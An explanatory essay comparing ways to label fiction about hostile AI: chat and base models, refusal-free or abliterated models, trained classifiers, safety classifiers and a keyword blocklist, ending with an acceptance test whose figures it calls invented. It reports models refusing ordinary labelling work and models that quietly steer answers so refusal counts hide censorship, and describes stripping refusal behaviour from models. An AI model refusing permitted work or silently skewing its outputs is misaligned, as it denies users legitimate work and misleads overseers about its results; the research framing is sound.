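Getting label probabilities from a model can also require changes to the software. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) used vLLM, a common program for running open models, and restricted the output to the permitted labels. The restriction applied to the words the model produced but not to the probabilities vLLM reported, so the researchers had to change two lines of vLLM's code. They also needed extra calls to the model when two labels began with the same token, as "hostile to crew" and "hostile to outsiders" do. Using "yes" and "no" as the labels avoids the extra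 calls.

Some commercial models return probabilities for a list of choices directly, but they can still refuse to answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that one of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, refused 11.7% of 168,322 questions and gave no probabilities or reason when it did. It refused 46% of lists of random choices but only 0.6% of yes/no questions. The researchers retried one refused request with various changes, and the model answered when they added a "none of the above" choice. At least some of these refusals seem to come from a list with no suitable answer, so a high refusal rate isn't always a sign of safety training. For stories, it may be safer to ask a separate yes/no question for each label.

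### What a base model gains and loses

Base models largely solve the refusal problem. *The Alignment Veto* compared 26 models on questions about cultural knowledge, some of them sensitive, and the base models refused almost none. Later training added refusals but didn't lower accuracy on the questions the models still answered. If story labelling works the same way, a base model would mainly help with the stories a chat model refuses, and wouldn't label the others any better.

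A base model might label the stories slightly worse than an instruction-trained one. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions on multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They read each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, much as a labelling program would use the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

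They also measured *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 labels and 75 are correct, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
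|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

The chat versions were more accurate in every pair, by 4.8 points on average, but their calibration error was 15.8 points higher. Most of the increase came from the training, and a little from the chat format. The training included both instruction training and safety training, so the comparison doesn't show which made the models overconfident.

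If a project has people available to check uncertain labels, good calibration is worth losing a few points of accuracy. When a model is 55% confident about the ship's computer and 98% confident about an obvious case, the program can send the first story to a person, but it has no basis for choosing between them if the model is 98% confident about both.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found a similar difference in accuracy in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. They tested open models of up to 9 billion parameters on sorting short requests, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", by what the user wants. Instruction training raised the average score by 1.2 to 9.5 points in all six pairs of base and instruction-trained models they could compare fairly. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B still tied for fifth place among 40 models. Instruction training had an inconsistent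 effect on calibration, but they measured calibration on only one dataset and let the models write their answers freely, which makes the probabilities harder to interpret.

Neither study gave the base models solved examples in the main comparison, so both probably understate what a base model can do with a few. But the studies used exam questions and alarm requests, which are much shorter than stories. A base model also has no safety training that would make it treat gore as hostility, but its training data includes plenty of fiction in which robots revolt, so it may predict a revolt when a story places a robot among corpses.

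Base models have considerable practical drawbacks. Companies that sell the strongest models don't normally offer the base versions, so most researchers would have to run an open model themselves. Five example stories of 2,000 words each add 10,000 words to every request, although the program can process them once and reuse the result. A base model also outputs only a label unless the prompt makes it continue with a reason or a quotation, and it follows such a format less reliably than a chat model does.

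### Models that rarely refuse

A permissive model is easier to use because it accepts ordinary instructions. Some AI developers keep internal versions of their models that are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and use them mainly to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer could use one of these to label its own training corpus and get most of the ability of its best released model. Outside researchers generally can't use these models, and no one appears to have published a test of how well they label fiction.

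Outsiders can download open permissive models instead. Their makers either train a model without examples of refusal or alter a finished model to remove most of its tendency to refuse. Both kinds usually come from hobbyists or small groups, who rarely publish evidence about how well the models label text.

The most direct evidence suggests that permissive models are less accurate labellers. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that safety-trained models detected hate speech with 69.0% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for uncensored models, which had minimal safety training. The uncensored models' labels also shifted more when the prompt assigned a political persona. A permissive labeller might therefore be more easily swayed by a prompt that describes the researcher as worried about rogue AI.

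This doesn't prove that safety training improves labels. The models differed in other ways, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim say that their results describe censored and uncensored models as people use them, not the effect of safety training alone. Isolating that effect would require matched copies of one model, with and without safety training. But the comparison is fair for someone choosing a labeller from the models that exist.

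A model that never refuses can also label very badly. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) had three open chat models label social-media posts as hate speech or not. They allowed only the outputs "True" and "False", so no model could refuse. The table gives each model's kappa with the majority verdict of three human annotators. The last row gives the average kappa between one annotator and the other two.

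| Labeller | Spanish posts | English posts, HateXplain | English posts, Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Human annotators | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Two of the three models agreed with people barely more often than expected by chance. The set-up put them at a disadvantage, because they ran in compressed form without a definition of hate speech, and the DeepSeek model normally reasons at length before it answers. Some of Llama's labels may also be hidden refusals, since the program discarded any other text the model might have written. Even so, an evaluation based only on refusal rate would have rated all three models as perfect.

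Altering a model to remove refusals can also change its other judgements. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this on a task that no model refuses, predicting whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall. A model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family each made 5,400 predictions before the alteration and 5,400 after. Given the same evidence, the altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose by 11 points in Qwen. A model altered this way might also interpret a fictional computer's ambiguous motives more charitably, but predicting share prices is very different from interpreting fiction, and the effect could easily go in the other direction.

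The altered Gemma that Fafuła used also came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions. He had to discard that run and repeat it. Researchers who download a permissive model should check the exact text it receives before attributing strange labels to the model itself.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested moral judgement, which is closer to labelling a murder, by suppressing refusal in three models and giving them 48 moral questions. Llama's score fell from 36 correct answers to 29, while random changes of the same size to its internal activity made almost no difference. OLMo went from 36 to 38 and Qwen from 42 to 39, both within the range that random changes produced. The damage therefore depends on the model, and 48 questions are too few to estimate its size reliably.

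A model that no longer refuses could still soften its labels. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examines political censorship in nine open models and warns that the models steered their answers instead of refusing, so censorship had not decreased but tests that only count refusals could no longer detect it. A permissive model might likewise agree to label every story about a murderous computer but call each one "conflict".

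A project with 1,880 refused stories and no time to read them all would still learn more from a permissive model's labels than from no labels, provided it checked a sample of the labels. But the evidence gives no reason to prefer a permissive model for stories that a good chat model already labels.

### Training a classifier on hand labels

A purpose-trained classifier learns from stories that readers have labelled. The researcher starts with a small language model that already represents text as numbers, and adds a final layer that turns those numbers into one probability for each label. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities match the readers' labels more closely, and the researcher then tests it on stories left out of training. The classifier produces only probabilities, so it can't refuse. Training on people's labels also avoids copying the gaps and biases of a cautious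 chat model.

Simple classifiers can match larger models on sensitive text. Ferrara and colleagues trained six on most of the 2,269 sentences that their experts had rated from polite to taboo. The best classifier correctly labeled 55% of the held-out sentences, compared with 52% for the best open language model given only an instruction. On taboo sentences, the best F1 scores were 0.57 for a trained classifier and 0.35 for a language model. But two of the six classifiers scored zero on taboo sentences, and none of these results is good enough for a corpus study.

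Those classifiers only counted words, which would be a serious weakness for stories, because "The robot killed the raider" and "The raider killed the robot" contain the same words. A classifier that represents word order can in principle tell them apart, but it still needs enough examples to learn that the difference matters.

A classifier's probabilities can be good enough to decide which stories a person should read. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) added a classification layer to a language model with 3 billion parameters and measured a calibration error of 9.4 points on a task with five categories. It recommends accepting labels automatically when the model is more than 90% confident and sending those below 70% to a person. On another task, with 14 separate labels, the error was only 1.7 points, mainly because most labels don't apply to most documents and the model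 correctly ruled them out. A hostile-AI classifier could get a similarly low but misleading error on a corpus where hostile AIs are rare.

The main drawback of training a classifier is the time needed to read the stories. At 20 minutes a story, labelling 1,000 takes about 330 hours. If 5% of them show a hostile AI, the classifier gets only 50 examples of one, perhaps ten of them gory. With so few, it might learn to treat gore as a sign of hostility, so the researcher would have to find more grim stories, both with and without a hostile AI. Many small models can also process only a few pages at a time, so a novel whose last chapter reveals the real killer remains difficult to label.

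### Why a safety classifier is a poor shortcut

Several companies and research groups offer ready-made safety classifiers, which a project without hand labels might consider using. These classifiers judge whether a text or request breaks a rule. Similarly, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes an OpenAI training method, grades a response as unsafe if it violates the content policy for its category. The hostile-AI label, however, records what a story depicts, whether or not the text breaks any rule.

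A short account, without gore, of the ship's computer killing two people probably breaks no rule, so a safety classifier would be correct to call it safe. A graphic account of the massacre might break a rule on violence, even though the robot in it is a hero. Treating "unsafe" as "hostile AI" would therefore mislabel both stories, even if the classifier applied its policy perfectly.

Chance and Chang (2026) tested this kind of substitution in *Policy Over Purpose*, a study of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride or belonging. They used 300 social-media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged how each post used the slur. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed and the rest were derogatory.

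Chance and Chang compared four moderation systems with four general models. The general models chose between "reclaimed" and "derogatory", but some of the moderation systems couldn't give those answers, so the researchers converted their outputs. They counted a post as derogatory if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request, if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe, or if ShieldGemma gave a probability above 50% that it violated a written policy on hate speech.

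Agreement with the community's majority verdict was poor, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and was right on 37% of the posts. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right on 59%. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two uses.

Classifiers built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, but WildGuard did worse than its general counterpart. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 performed almost equally well, and GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation system.

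The test is arguably unfair to the classifiers, since WildGuard screens requests to chatbots and the posts weren't requests. Chance and Chang accept this and say that their results don't show the systems failing at their intended jobs. But anyone who used a safety classifier to find hostile AIs would face the same mismatch, which is a good reason not to use one for that.

Changing the policy can help a little. ShieldGemma takes its policy from the prompt, and when Chance and Chang added that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The change also raised the risk of missing real abuse, because it lowered the violation scores of derogatory posts by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. A researcher could try writing the definition of hostile AI as a ShieldGemma policy, but there is no evidence on how well the model would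 apply a rule so different from the ones it was trained on.

### What a blocklist can and can't find

A *blocklist* flags documents by matching words and rules, without using a language model. It never refuses, costs very little to run on billions of documents, and gives the same result every time. The best-documented blocklist for text about AI is the one Tice and colleagues used to remove such text from their training corpus.

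Their list has 685 terms in nine categories. Of these, 221 flag a document on their own. They include fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "LLM". The others flag a document only if it contains both one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "robot" or "autonomous system", and a term such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction" from one of four other groups. The two terms can be anywhere in the document.

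Tice and colleagues developed the list with 529 documents they labelled by hand. In 230 of these, an AI or another intelligent non-human was misaligned or in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230, a recall (sensitivity) of 100%, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for the later stage of base training.

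The researchers designed the list to catch those 230 documents, so a perfect score on them wouldn't guarantee one on new documents. They also found many of the 230 by searching for science-fiction terms or taking articles from AI safety websites, which favours text with the expected vocabulary. The list could miss the story about the ore carrier if the captain only calls the computer "Mother".

High recall comes with low *precision*, the share of flagged documents that belong in the category. Tice and colleagues accepted this deliberately and say that their rules are probably unsuitable for training a commercial model. They don't report precision, but if 0.5% of the data showed a hostile AI and the list caught all of it, only about 5% of the flagged data (0.5 / 9.3) would belong under the hostile-AI label.

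Two of the flagged documents, for example, don't show an AI acting against the people it serves. One is a news report about a public discussion of military ethics, which mentions a robot that looks for land mines. The other is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a free networking course before the guest imagines a genocidal conflict between humans and an equally intelligent species. Removing them made sense because the experiment needed a corpus with as little discussion of AI as possible.

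The list would be even less useful for separating hostile AIs from friendly ones in fiction. The loyal robot's story contains "robot" and very likely "kill". A gentle 300-page novel about a robot on a farm probably contains the word "dangerous" somewhere. The list would flag nearly every story about AI, so its specificity on them would be close to zero.

The list could still do a useful first pass over a general corpus. If it flags the 9.3% of documents that might contain a hostile AI, a slower and more accurate labeller only has to read those. Tice and colleagues suggest this kind of multi-stage filter for future work. The final total would leave out every story that the list missed, so someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged documents.

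### An acceptance test

Researchers can compare a chat model, a base model, a trained classifier and a blocklist on the same hand-labelled stories. A reasonable test set has 400 stories, 200 dark and 200 mild, with a hostile AI in half of each group. Readers should judge how graphic a story is separately from who does the harm, and should finish labelling before any system is run. No test story should have been used as a prompt example, as training data, or to choose keywords or cut-offs.

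The researcher then reports the refusal rate, sensitivity and specificity separately for dark and mild stories. The results below are invented. Sensitivity and specificity cover only the stories that the candidate answered.

| Candidate | Stories | Refused | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained chat model | Mild | 0% | 92% | 96% |
| Safety-trained chat model | Dark | 10% | 80% | 80% |
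| Permissive model | Mild | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| Permissive model | Dark | 0% | 88% | 62% |
| Trained classifier | Mild | 0% | 86% | 93% |
| Trained classifier | Dark | 0% | 84% | 90% |

The chat model looks best on mild stories alone, but it refuses a tenth of the dark ones and mislabels a fifth of the rest. The permissive model avoids the refusals but labels 38 of the 100 harmless dark stories "hostile AI". The classifier is the least sensitive of the three on mild stories, but only its labels could support a comparison between gory and bloodless fiction.

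The refusals also need a breakdown by correct label. If 15 of the chat model's 20 refusals were on stories with a hostile AI, the model would identify only 68 of the 100 hostile AIs in the dark stories, even though its sensitivity is 80% on the stories it labels.

With 100 stories in each group, the smallest gap between dark and mild stories that is unlikely to be due to chance is about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point gap requires roughly 300 stories in each group. If a model refused none of the 200 dark stories, its true refusal rate would probably be below 1.5%, at least for stories like those in the test.

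A sensible standard is that a candidate refuses no more than 2% of the dark stories and that its sensitivity and specificity each fall by less than 10 points from mild stories to dark ones. The researcher should also set minimum scores for both groups, since a labeller that is equally bad on both would otherwise pass. The right minimums depend on the project. If hostile AIs are rare in the corpus, specificity matters most.

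The test set contains far more dark and hostile stories than most corpora do, so its overall averages don't apply to them. If 30% of the hostile-AI stories in a corpus are dark, the trained classifier's sensitivity would be 0.3 × 84% + 0.7 × 86%, or 85.4%. The same weighting works for specificity, using the share of dark stories among the harmless ones. Reading a random sample of the corpus by hand can provide estimates of both shares.
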